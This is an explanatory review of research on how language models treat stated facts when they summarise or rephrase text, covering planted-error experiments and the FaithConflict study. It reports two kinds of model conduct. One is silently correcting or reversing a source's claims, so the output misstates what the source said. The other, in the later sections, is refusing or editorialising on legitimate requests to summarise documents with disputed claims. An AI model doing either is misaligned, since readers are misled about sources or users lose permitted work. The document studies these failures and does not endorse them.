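# How language models treat stated facts when they rewrite and summarise text

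## What is a model doing with the facts in a text it rewrites?

When a language model summarises a report, paraphrases an article, tidies a draft or condenses notes, it has two sources of facts. One is the text itself, which contains claims such as dates, names, figures and reported remarks. The other is the model's training, which covered a great deal of other writing about the world. The two usually agree, so people don't notice that the model has both. When the text has a date wrong, the output may contain the text's date, the date from training, both or neither.

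### How a model produces a rewrite

The basic operation is prediction of the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly the unit is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) To write, the system picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the word after it. A summary comes about in the same way. The system receives an instruction and an article and continues from there, so that the probability of each word $w_t$ in the summary is

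$$p(w_t \mid \text{instruction},\ \text{source},\ w_1,\dots,w_{t-1};\ \theta)$$

Here the source is the text to be rewritten, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Everything between the bar and the semicolon is the context, which is the text the model can read when it is used, including the words it has already produced. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from $\theta$ alone, without being given a text. Chat assistants also go through post-training, a later stage that teaches a text predictor to follow instructions. This changes $\theta$ but not the procedure.

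No output word depends on only one of the two. Even a word copied straight from the article depends on the weights, since the weights do the copying, and even a remembered date depends on the context, which made the date relevant. What varies is how much each contributes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, measured the source's contribution by running the same model with the source and without it, and taking the ratio:

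$$\frac{p_\theta(w_t \mid \text{source},\ \text{instruction},\ w_{<t})}{p_\theta(w_t \mid \text{instruction},\ w_{<t})}$$

A ratio well above 1 means that the source made the word more likely, while a ratio near 1 means that the word was about as likely without the source. In the paper's opening example, LLaMA, a model from Meta, was asked how many times Argentina had won the World Cup. It answered "Two", despite having been given a document that listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, in part because its training data was out of date.

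Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the numbers the network computes while it reads and writes, and not the weights. An article with the wrong year for an event therefore cannot overwrite the year the model learned in training. Both years remain available during the same computation, and a new conversation without the article starts from the learned year again.

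The procedure also includes no separate step for checking truth. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with three prompts. The model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a line about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". The first is a fact about the world, the second is part of a rhyme, and the third is a fact about a novel, but the network produces all three by the same operation. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that the models are trained to predict the next word, but argues that this is too narrow a description of what they do.

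### Faithfulness and factuality

Two separate standards apply to a rewrite. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is agreement with the world, whether or not the source says so. For a single claim that appears in the source and again in the output, there are four cases:

| | Output true | Output false |
|---|---|---|
| **Source true** | Faithful and factual | Neither: the model has garbled a correct source |
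| **Source false** | **Factual but unfaithful: the model has changed what the source said** | Faithful but not factual, if the output repeats the source's error |

The cell in bold is silent correction, in which a model replaces a source's claim with the version from its parametric knowledge without telling the reader. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. When a user asks for a summary of the student's work, the model calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is correct, but a teacher who reads only the summary will conclude that the student knew it.

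In the Argentina example, the model also replaced a fact in the text with one from memory, but this time the source was right and the model's memory was out of date. Such substitutions sometimes correct an error and sometimes introduce one, and a reader who has only the output cannot tell which.

The grid also puts some different cases in the same cell. If a source wrongly says 1923 and the summary wrongly says 1930, the pair goes in the bottom right-hand cell, even though the summary is unfaithful. The grid has no cell for a claim that the source never made.

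### Reporting a claim and asserting it

Whether replacing a false date with a true one is a fault depends on what kind of statement a summary makes. To assert something is to claim that it is true. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which a speaker utters it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives this example: "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this asserts the whole conditional, but doesn't assert that it is raining. A "said that" sentence works in much the same way. "The article says the bridge opened in 1923" is true if the article says so, even if the date is wrong.

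A summary is normally a kind of report. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) treat summarising as passing on what a source contains, whether or not it is true. They apply the same rule to clinical notes, where an extract should give a patient's symptoms as the patient described them, even if the description conflicts with medical knowledge.

Summaries rarely attribute every claim to the source. A one-line summary of a news story is a bare statement, and readers understand from the context that it reports what the story says. If someone pastes the same line into a briefing, it reads as an assertion. People who would rather have the model fix a false date therefore have a point, since a faithful summary of a false source spreads the error. Some rewriting jobs are also not reports. A person who asks a model to polish their own draft will assert the result under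 their own name, and would presumably want to be told that a date is wrong. Telling them about the error is different from correcting it for them or leaving it unmentioned.

### One sentence, six rewrites

An invented newspaper sentence might read, "The mayor said the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, may close for repairs in May." The bridge opened in 1932. Besides the false date, the sentence contains an attribution ("the mayor said") and a hedge ("may"). A model rewriting the sentence could do any of the following.

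| What happens | Output |
|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | According to the mayor, repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, in May. |
| Silent correction | According to the mayor, repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1932, in May. |
| Lost attribution | Repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, in May. |
| Lost hedge | According to the mayor, repairs will close the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, in May. |
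| Omission | According to the mayor, repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge in May. |
| Faithful rewrite with a note | According to the mayor, repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in 1923, in May. Note: the article gives 1923, but the bridge opened in 1932. |

The rewrites that lose the attribution or the hedge mislead, even though they keep the opening year exactly as the newspaper gave it. Losing the attribution turns a single official's remark into plain fact, and losing the hedge turns a possible closure into a planned one. A claim's epistemic standing consists of its hedge, attribution and date, which show readers how far to trust it. The date here is when the claim was made, so a rewrite that dropped the day the mayor spoke would also lower the claim's standing.

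Omission is hard to judge from one example. A summary has to leave things out, and the opening year is the least newsworthy item in the sentence. But leaving it out also removes the error, and the output alone doesn't show whether the model dropped the year because it was padding or because it clashed with the model's training. Li and colleagues count omission separately from keeping the false name, restoring the true one, or printing both.

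The mayor may have said 1923, or the reporter may have introduced the error. If the mayor did say it, the silently corrected version attributes to the mayor a date the mayor never gave.

The rewrite with a note avoids most of this. Zahraei and colleagues accept an output that reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer, and count every other treatment as a failure, including softening a claim the source states firmly. A note also helps when the model's memory is wrong, as with Argentina, because the reader still has the source's version next to the mistaken note.

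### Early work on invented content

Some of the earlier research on summaries addressed a different problem, that they contained information missing from the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from each of four systems and mark every stretch that the article did not support. The researchers called these stretches hallucinations and sorted them by origin. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, as when a system described Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, as a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article, such as the forename "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith.

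Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination, as did 77% of the summaries that BBC journalists wrote. The journalists' summaries were the introductory sentences of the articles, and they often included background missing from the rest of the article. The systems were trained on these kinds of sentences, so they learned to make some of their additions from the training data.

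A fact that a model adds from outside the text can be true. One system correctly gave the year of the mayoral election, 2016, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues argued that true additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. The question rarely mattered in their data, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

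Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much higher proportion of true additions than Maynez and colleagues did. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by the model BART. Of these, 15.5% were absent from the source but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to verify. In their example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they counted. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if everything in it was correct, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each item separately.

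To sort true additions from false ones, Cao and colleagues compared an item's probability with and without the source, reasoning that the source should do little to raise the probability of a wrong name. With this comparison and a check on whether the item appeared in the article, they classified items as factual or not with 91% accuracy, against 81% for the check alone. Shi and colleagues later made a similar comparison for single words.

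*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allowed that true additions could improve a summary. All of this concerns details the source leaves out, and the categories fit badly when a model corrects a stated fact without saying so. The year 1932 appears nowhere in the bridge article, so by origin it is extrinsic. Li and colleagues class the same kind of change as intrinsic, because it contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues defined a factual hallucination as correct information that the document lacks, which would cover 1932, yet their annotators were to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted its article. The Juncker summary keeps everything the article said about him, whereas replacing 1923 with 1932 removes the date the article gave.

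### Two simple hypotheses

There are two very simple accounts of what a model will do with the bridge sentence. In the first, facts are fixed in the weights and override the text, so the model writes 1932 regardless of the article or the instruction. In the second, facts are whatever is in the context, so the model writes 1923 and would just as readily write 1832 if the article gave that year. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) names both extremes in its title, with the sloth as the first and the chameleon as the second.

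Testing either account requires a knowledge conflict, in which the source contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, so researchers must first establish that the model has the fact. A summary that keeps 1923 proves little if the model could not have dated the bridge without the source. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted an answer as parametric knowledge only if the model gave it consistently under several wordings of the prompt. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, built their documents around questions that every model in the study answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided.

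Each account has some experimental support. Shi and colleagues tested models on passages in which a random name replaced the true answer. LLaMA's 30-billion-parameter version gave the planted name 9.6% of the time, while FLAN-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, gave it 73% of the time. This contrast somewhat overstates the support for both accounts. LLaMA scored only 23.8% on the unaltered passages, so part of its low score reflects weakness at the task, and FLAN-T5 had already trained on the dataset behind the test.

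Sun and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got results that neither account predicts. Both the text and the models' parametric knowledge affected answers in some tasks that should have used only one of them. When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question, a conflicting passage made almost no difference. When the models had to draw an answer only from the passage, accuracy fell if the passage contradicted their parametric knowledge and fell further if it was absurd. A contradictory passage also lowered accuracy when the models were told to ignore it and answer from memory.

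Newer models tend to follow the text, at least in multiple-choice tests. Luo and colleagues found that five recent models mostly picked the document's false answer, though GPT and Claude relied on their parametric knowledge more often than the others. The models were best at resisting one set of openly counterfactual documents, which is further evidence against the idea that models follow any context they are given. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict.

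These tests use question answering, though, which requires the model to assert something, whereas a summary only reports what the source says. A model that answers "1932" when someone asks when a bridge opened could properly write 1923 when it summarises an article that gives that date. Its answers to questions are therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when rewriting. To test rewriting, an experimenter has to plant an error in a source and look for it in the rewrite.

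## If the source contains a factual error, does the model keep it?

Researchers tested this before chat assistants existed by planting errors in texts. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They measured this with a memorisation ratio, $M_R = p_o/(p_o+p_s)$, where $p_o$ is the share of answers giving the original name and $p_s$ the share giving the planted one. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of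 Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, made the same kind of swap in news articles and tested PEGASUS and BART, two models further trained to summarise. On XSum, a collection of articles with one-sentence summaries, PEGASUS gave the planted name a probability 0.55 to 0.74 lower than it gave the real name in the unaltered article. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries keep more of the article's wording, the drop was 0.24 to 0.45.

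### A thousand altered Wikipedia texts

Those models had been trained on the one task they performed. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on general assistants, which are given only an instruction. They took 1,000 random texts from a large set of Wikipedia passages and swapped the names in them by two methods. For a soft swap, they added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name in BERT, an older language model, then replaced the name with the vocabulary word whose numbers were closest to the result. This might change "Einstein" to "Bohr". For a hard swap, they asked GPT-4o for a different name of the same type, with similar length and capitalisation, and gave it the example of changing Albert Einstein to Isaac Newton.

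Eight models from 2024 and 2025, five from OpenAI and three from Meta's Llama series, then received the altered texts. The instruction for summaries was only "Summarize the given text." The rephrasing instruction also asked the model to preserve the meaning. The texts contained ordinary errors in names. Models may treat sensitive claims differently, since Zahraei and colleagues trace silent overriding of the source to alignment training.

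A program searched each output for the true name and the planted name. An output with only the true name counts as a silent correction, which Li and colleagues call harmful factuality. For GPT-4o's summaries of texts with soft swaps, the results were:

| Part of the text | True name restored | Planted name kept | Both | Neither | Restored, as a share of names that appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
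| First quarter | 11.81% | 15.78% | 1.47% | 70.94% | 41% |
| Middle half | 2.35% | 5.00% | 0.12% | 92.54% | 31% |
| Last quarter | 0.97% | 3.65% | 0.10% | 95.28% | 21% |
| Whole text | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 83.34% | 32% |

GPT-4o kept the planted name about twice as often as it restored the true one. It restored the true name most often early in the text. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because models give more weight to the opening of a text, or because Wikipedia articles tend to put the important information first.

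### What the omitted names do to the percentages

The 5.35% is a share of all the swapped names, including the 83.34% for which the summary contained neither the false name nor the true one. When one of the two names did appear, GPT-4o restored the true one 32% of the time (the last column of the table).

The 5% is the share of all a source's wrong names that the model silently fixes in its summary. If a name appears in the summary and the source had it wrong, the chance that the model has changed it is nearer to one in three. Neither figure shows whether the model dropped some names because they clashed with its training. Testing that would require the omission rate for the same names in the unaltered texts, which Li and colleagues don't give.

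Excluding names that the summaries omitted also shrinks the effect of position. Across all names, GPT-4o restored those in the first quarter of a text twelve times as often as those in the last quarter. Among names that appeared in the summary, it restored first-quarter names only twice as often. Most of the twelvefold gap therefore arises because summaries mention few names from late in a text.

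Even the twofold gap may have a simpler cause. Many names near the start of an article occur again further down, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the swap covered the later mentions. If it didn't, the model could have copied the true name from later in the text instead of recalling it from training. Li and colleagues checked whether repetition mattered by excluding every name that occurred more than once, using GPT-4o and hard swaps. The restoration rate in the first quarter fell from 4.39% to 1.67%, compared with 0.98% in the middle and 0.64% at the end, and they concluded that the trend held. But the omission rate in the first quarter also rose, from 61% to 78%. Among the names it didn't omit, GPT-4o restored 7.4% in the first quarter, 8.5% in the middle and 6.8% in the last. On these figures, position makes hardly any difference, at least for hard swaps, though GPT-4o still silently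 corrected some names in every part of the text.

### Larger models, and rephrasing instead of summarising

Larger models restored more names. In summaries with soft swaps, the rate rose from 1.88% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 4.78% for the 8-billion one, and from 2.81% for GPT-4o-mini to 5.35% for GPT-4o. The same calculation as before, leaving out omitted names, gives these shares for all eight models:

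| Model | Summary, soft swap | Summary, hard swap | Rephrasing, soft swap | Rephrasing, hard swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3B | 13% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama 8B | 20% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| o1 | 25% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 14% | 8% | 5% |

Larger models' tendency to restore more names is clear for soft swaps but weak for hard ones, where the three Llama models differ by less than two points. One exception is o4-mini, which restored more names than o1 even though its name suggests it is a smaller model. Li and colleagues take the trend as a sign that more knowledgeable models are more prone to unrequested corrections. But they didn't first check which of the facts each model could state, so larger models may have restored more names only because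 they could state more of the facts.

In summaries, every model except the smallest Llama restored soft swaps at two to just over three times the rate of hard swaps. One plausible reason is that a soft swap always puts in a single vocabulary word, even where the original name had several, so it can leave a phrase that no human author would write. Hard swaps look more like the mistakes people make, so their lower rates are probably a better guide to what happens when an ordinary document contains a wrong name. But the overall rates come from texts in which all the names had changed, while a real article usually has one or two errors among many correct statements. It isn't clear whether this difference raises or lowers the rates, because a text full of errors looks more suspicious but also gives the model fewer correct details from which to recall the right name.

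Rephrasing at first looks worse than summarising. GPT-4o restored 10.47% of soft-swapped names when rephrasing, twice its rate in summaries. But a paraphrase has room for more of the names, and once the omitted ones are out of the count, GPT-4o's share falls from 32% in summaries to 20% in paraphrases. All eight models, under both kinds of swap, restored a smaller share when rephrasing. (GPT-4o's rephrasing figures don't fit together perfectly. Its overall rate of 10.47% is below its rates for the first quarter, the middle and the last quarter of the text, which were 18.0%, 16.6% and 13.7%. An overall rate can't be lower than all its parts, so these must be separate runs with different sets of altered names.)

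### False data turned into sentences

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same conflict but found very little of it. They gave models short lists of facts, each consisting of a subject, relation and object, to write out as one or a few natural sentences. The facts came from questions about Czech and Slovak life, written by native speakers. For each set of true facts, the researchers built a counterfactual version by swapping in real people, places or dates of the same type, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open-weight models of 1.7 to 122 billion parameters produced more than 100,000 outputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers.

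A model judge, Kimi K3, scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the given facts. On matched items, the average was 4.49 for true input, 4.46 for fictional and 4.44 for counterfactual. Before rounding, counterfactual input scored 0.049 points lower than true input. The fictional version serves as a control, because a model has learned nothing in training about an invented person that could conflict with the input. It still scored 0.030 points lower than true input, presumably because odd input is harder to put into words. Conflict with what the model learned in training can therefore account for only about 0.02 of the 0.049 points.

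Some outputs plainly contradicted the source. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. The prompt had instructed the model to use only the information given and to keep every number and date exactly.

A small average gap can include a fair number of cases like these. Under the judge's marking scheme, an output with one wrong fact and no other fault loses one point. If each additional error took off one point, a gap of 0.049 would mean about five more faulty outputs in every hundred. If some errors took off more, the number would be lower. The closest match in Li and colleagues' data is rephrasing with hard swaps, where the eight models restored between 0.7% and 3.1% of the altered names. The units differ (names in one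 study, whole outputs in the other), but the two results are much closer than "one in three" and "0.049 points" suggest. This doesn't explain why summaries, and soft swaps in particular, produced so much more silent correction.

### How much knowledge the task needs

Whether a model keeps an error may depend partly on the task. In tests by Sun and colleagues, passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training barely affected copying but lowered accuracy on tasks that required knowledge. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible version gave Mars's gravity as the cause and the absurd version gave a dance party.

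GPT-5.2, the largest and newest model tested, was not more robust than the smaller ones. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its belief, the widest gap of any model. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a matching passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an absurd one.

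Sun and colleagues place paraphrasing between copying and tasks that need background knowledge. If that is right, a close paraphrase should keep most of a source's errors, and a short summary in the model's own words should keep fewer, though they didn't test summaries. They also found that repeating a passage made models follow it at least as well as adding an explanation of why it was right. Models may therefore be more likely to keep an error that a source states several times than one it states once, though none of these studies tested this in a rewrite.

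### Famous and obscure facts

A model can restore a correct fact only if it has learned it. Models train heavily on material like Wikipedia texts, whereas Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts because models would have learned them less well. When they asked their nine models to classify each input as true, counterfactual or fictional, the best was right 54% of the time, and the smallest did hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. Many of the planted errors in that study therefore probably contradicted nothing the models had learned.

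The models' knowledge must explain part of the difference, but other results in the study suggest it isn't the main cause. If it were, the larger models, which classified the inputs best, should have had the larger penalty, but theirs was about 0.02 points, compared with 0.07 for the small models. Grouping the outputs by how the model itself had classified the input gives a similar result. The large models scored 4.92 on input they had classified as counterfactual and 4.94 on input they had classified as true, and the medium-sized models scored slightly higher on input they had classified as counterfactual. However, the large models' scores are so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to show.

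Longpre and colleagues varied how well known the planted name was. On questions close to the training data, the model followed the text more often when the planted name was famous than when it was obscure. When the answer had not occurred in training, the name's fame was only weakly related to how often the model followed the text.

A model also doesn't always use a fact it has learned. After Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the memorisation ratio on familiar questions fell from about 27% to 2%. Song and colleagues did the same with altered articles, and in one comparison PEGASUS's gap between real and planted names shrank from 0.73 to 0.13. Nothing in this training would have made the models lose the facts, so they more likely learned to copy the name from the text.

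### Does the model notice the error?

If an article says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, a model might still write "1932". This might be because something in its processing detects the error, or only because "1932" is the likelier word after "opened in", which wouldn't require detecting anything. How the network produces one date rather than the other is a question about its internals, but some evidence can be found in its outputs.

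Models rarely correct an error openly in a rewrite. When Li and colleagues swapped names throughout the source text, at most 1.6% of the swapped names led to a summary containing both the true name and the planted one. Some of these summaries made explicit corrections, such as "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro" for a text that called Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world. Others mistakenly treated the two names as separate people or places.

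A model's ability to spot an error seems largely independent of whether it corrects one. DeepSeek V4 Pro classified only 49% of Kochelka and colleagues' inputs correctly, but when it wrote sentences from them, its scores for true, fictional and counterfactual input stayed within 0.03 points of each other. The best classifier of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, was also the most faithful writer. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern across 300 false premises. Models reliably correct a false claim shown on its own, but often go along with the same claim when it is part of a request to carry out a task. Chen and colleagues call this a failure, but in a summary it would be faithful to keep the claim, preferably with a note about the error.

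If models correct errors because they notice them, they should also correct glaring errors more often than subtle ones. The evidence is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found that when a passage had a word where a date or number belonged, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Song and colleagues found somewhat larger gaps for less likely names. But Li and colleagues found little change when they increased the noise in their soft swaps, which should make the planted name a worse fit. GPT-4o's rate stayed at about 5.4%, and GPT-4.1's rose only from 5.88% to 6.25%, a difference that could be chance.

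### Instructions and compression

The two main studies also gave the models different instructions. Li and colleagues' summary prompt didn't mention errors or outside knowledge, and adding an instruction to use only the text roughly halved the corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Kochelka and colleagues' standard prompt already included a strict version of this instruction. They then tried a prompt that also told the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it looked false, and not to correct or hedge it. The average score worsened by 0.012 points, and nearly half the outputs were identical word for word. The standard prompt had left little for the new one to add, so this result doesn't show that instructions are useless. The effect also varied by model. With the stronger wording, Llama 4 Scout lost 0.188 points and the smallest Gemma model gained 0.121.

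Compression is the explanation with the most consistent support. Listing facts requires none, because every fact has to appear and the name is there to copy. A paraphrase requires a little, and a summary requires a lot. In Li and colleagues' data, silent correction increased with the amount of compression for every model and both kinds of swap. Song and colleagues' older summarisers showed the same contrast between XSum and the more extractive CNN/DailyMail, and they too suggest that the wording of the summaries is the reason. Longpre and colleagues reduced the memorisation ratio to almost zero by switching to a model that could only pick a stretch of the passage as its answer, although that model picked the wrong stretch at least 15% of the time.

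GPT-4o restored a larger share of names in summaries than in paraphrases, and this can't be fully explained by summaries keeping the most important names, which a model may know best. For names in the first quarter of the text with soft swaps, it restored 41% of those that appeared in summaries and 22% of those that appeared in paraphrases. For names central to the article's theme, the figures were 43% and 22%. Summaries select even among central names, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that a model composing a new sentence has less of the source's phrasing to follow, so the words it has learned to expect have more influence.

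The models' age may also matter. The models Kochelka and colleagues tested are mostly newer than those in Li and colleagues' study, and no experiment has tested both generations on both tasks. GPT-5.2's results in Sun and colleagues' tests are a reason not to assume that newer models are free of the problem.

### Who scores the output

Kochelka and colleagues' result depends heavily on the judge. The penalty for counterfactual input was 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the sentences, more than three times the penalty when Kimi K3 scored the same sentences. The judges' lists of errors differ even more. For the large models, DeepSeek flagged unsupported information in 3.2% of outputs from input the models had classified as true and 10.7% of outputs from input they had classified as counterfactual. The corresponding figures for Kimi were 0.6% and 0.7%.

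Kimi is better supported than DeepSeek. On 108 outputs that the researchers scored by hand after fixing the judge's prompt, Kimi's agreement with them was 0.71 and DeepSeek's was 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But Kimi is biased towards outputs from true input, which it scored 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, compared with 0.16 points higher for outputs from counterfactual input. That difference is several times the penalty Kimi found, so the true penalty could be zero.

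Sun and colleagues traced this kind of bias to the judge's parametric knowledge. They had GPT-4o mark answers against a reference, and on 50 examples it agreed with human markers less (0.79) than the humans agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, a passage said that most toothache can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer repeated the passage and agreed with the reference, which was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A judge with this bias will underestimate how faithfully models reproduce false sources.

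Li and colleagues' rates do not have this problem, because they came from a text search, but the search can miscount in other ways. It counts a name as restored whenever the true name appears without the planted one, even if the output uses the true name for something else, as "Washington" can be a general or a city. It also counts a name as omitted if the model used another form of it, such as "IBM" for "International Business Machines". Some of the 83% that GPT-4o seemed to leave out may therefore have been in the summary as another form of the planted name or the true one.

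## How does safety training affect the reporting of claims a model rejects?

The false claims in the tests described so far were mostly wrong names and dates, which rarely harm anyone. Some sources make more harmful claims. A moderator may need a summary of a post that calls vaccines poisonous, and a court may need a record of what a witness said about a religious group. Developers train chat assistants not to spread misinformation or stereotypes, and this training may conflict with a request to report what a source says. Zahraei and colleagues tested what models do in such cases.

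### 940 pairs of documents

Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and announces the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The researchers filled one copy with a claim that models should accept (the confirming version) and the other with a conflicting claim that models should reject (the opposing version). Only the claim differs, so any systematic difference between the two summaries must come from it.

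| Group | Category | Pairs | What an opposing document might assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Health misinformation | 52 | COVID-19 vaccines permanently change human DNA |
| Safety | Scientific misinformation | 52 | Satellites have proved that the Earth is flat |
| Safety | Social bias | 102 | People with mental illness are inherently dangerous |
| Safety | Direct social bias | 180 | Members of a named religion are criminals |
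| Capability | Factual counterfactuals | 52 | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| Capability | Mathematics | 55 | The integral of $x^3$ is $x^4 + C$ |
| Capability | Hard mathematics | 141 | The second derivative of $x^5$ is $5x^3$ |
| Subjective | History and morals | 102 | The Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated |
| Subjective | Politics | 102 | Schools should teach only abstinence |
| Subjective | Open scientific questions | 102 | Cosmology supports the multiverse |

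The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and asked each for a one-sentence summary of every document. A model judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted each output into one of eight classes. The examples below are invented outputs for a document that says a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behaviour | Example | Counts as faithful? |
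|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
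| Reframing | This satirical text imagines a study about the Sun. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

When the source is false, a silent reversal is a silent correction. The main measure is the gap between a model's faithfulness on the two versions:

$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{confirming}} - F_{\text{opposing}}$$

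Here $F$ is the percentage of outputs in the first two classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful on 99.0% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Claude was faithful only to the confirming version in 311 of the 940 pairs and only to the opposing version in 7, which gives the same gap, $(311-7)/940 = 32.3\%$.

The gap measures unequal treatment, so a model that distorted both versions equally often would score zero.

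### Similar gaps, different failures

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 points to Claude's 32.3. The final 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, had a gap of 31.4 points, close to Claude's, but the two models behaved very differently. On opposing documents in the safety group, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu 3 70B, which was tested at the training stage before its final version, silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer 24.4% of the time, which counts as faithful.

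A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the source. Claude refused 19.4% of all opposing documents. If refusals counted as acceptable, its faithfulness on these documents would rise to about 86% and its gap would fall to about 13 points. Claude also added an open correction to 23.4% of the opposing documents in the capability group. Readers can see both refusals and open corrections, so most of Claude's gap on these summaries is visible to them. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats a hedge and a reversal alike. They chose not to weight the failures by severity because any weights would be arbitrary.

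Claude's failures were also concentrated in documents containing stereotypes. It faithfully reported only 25.2% of the opposing documents of this kind, compared with 87.5% of those containing health and scientific misinformation. GPT-4o's rates were much closer, at 58.9% and 64.4%.

Dangerous content alone doesn't seem to make a model override a text. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in questions about clinical trials with things such as unknown words and toxic substances. Frontier models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. One possible reason for the difference is that a model has read many refutations of the claim that vaccines change DNA, but none of an invented trial.

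### Size and topic

In most model families, the gap grew with model size. It rose from 7.2 to 26.1 points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, from 14.3 to 21.1 between the two Aya models, and from 10.7 to 13.5 between the two Gemma models. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models hold stronger beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have been reinforced more to suppress conflicting claims.

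Larger models don't always have larger gaps, though. After only the first stage of post-training, Tulu 3 70B had a smaller gap than the 8B version (4.2 against 6.3). The pattern also doesn't hold across model families, since GPT-4o (20.5) and DeepSeek-V3 (15.8) both had smaller gaps than Llama 70B.

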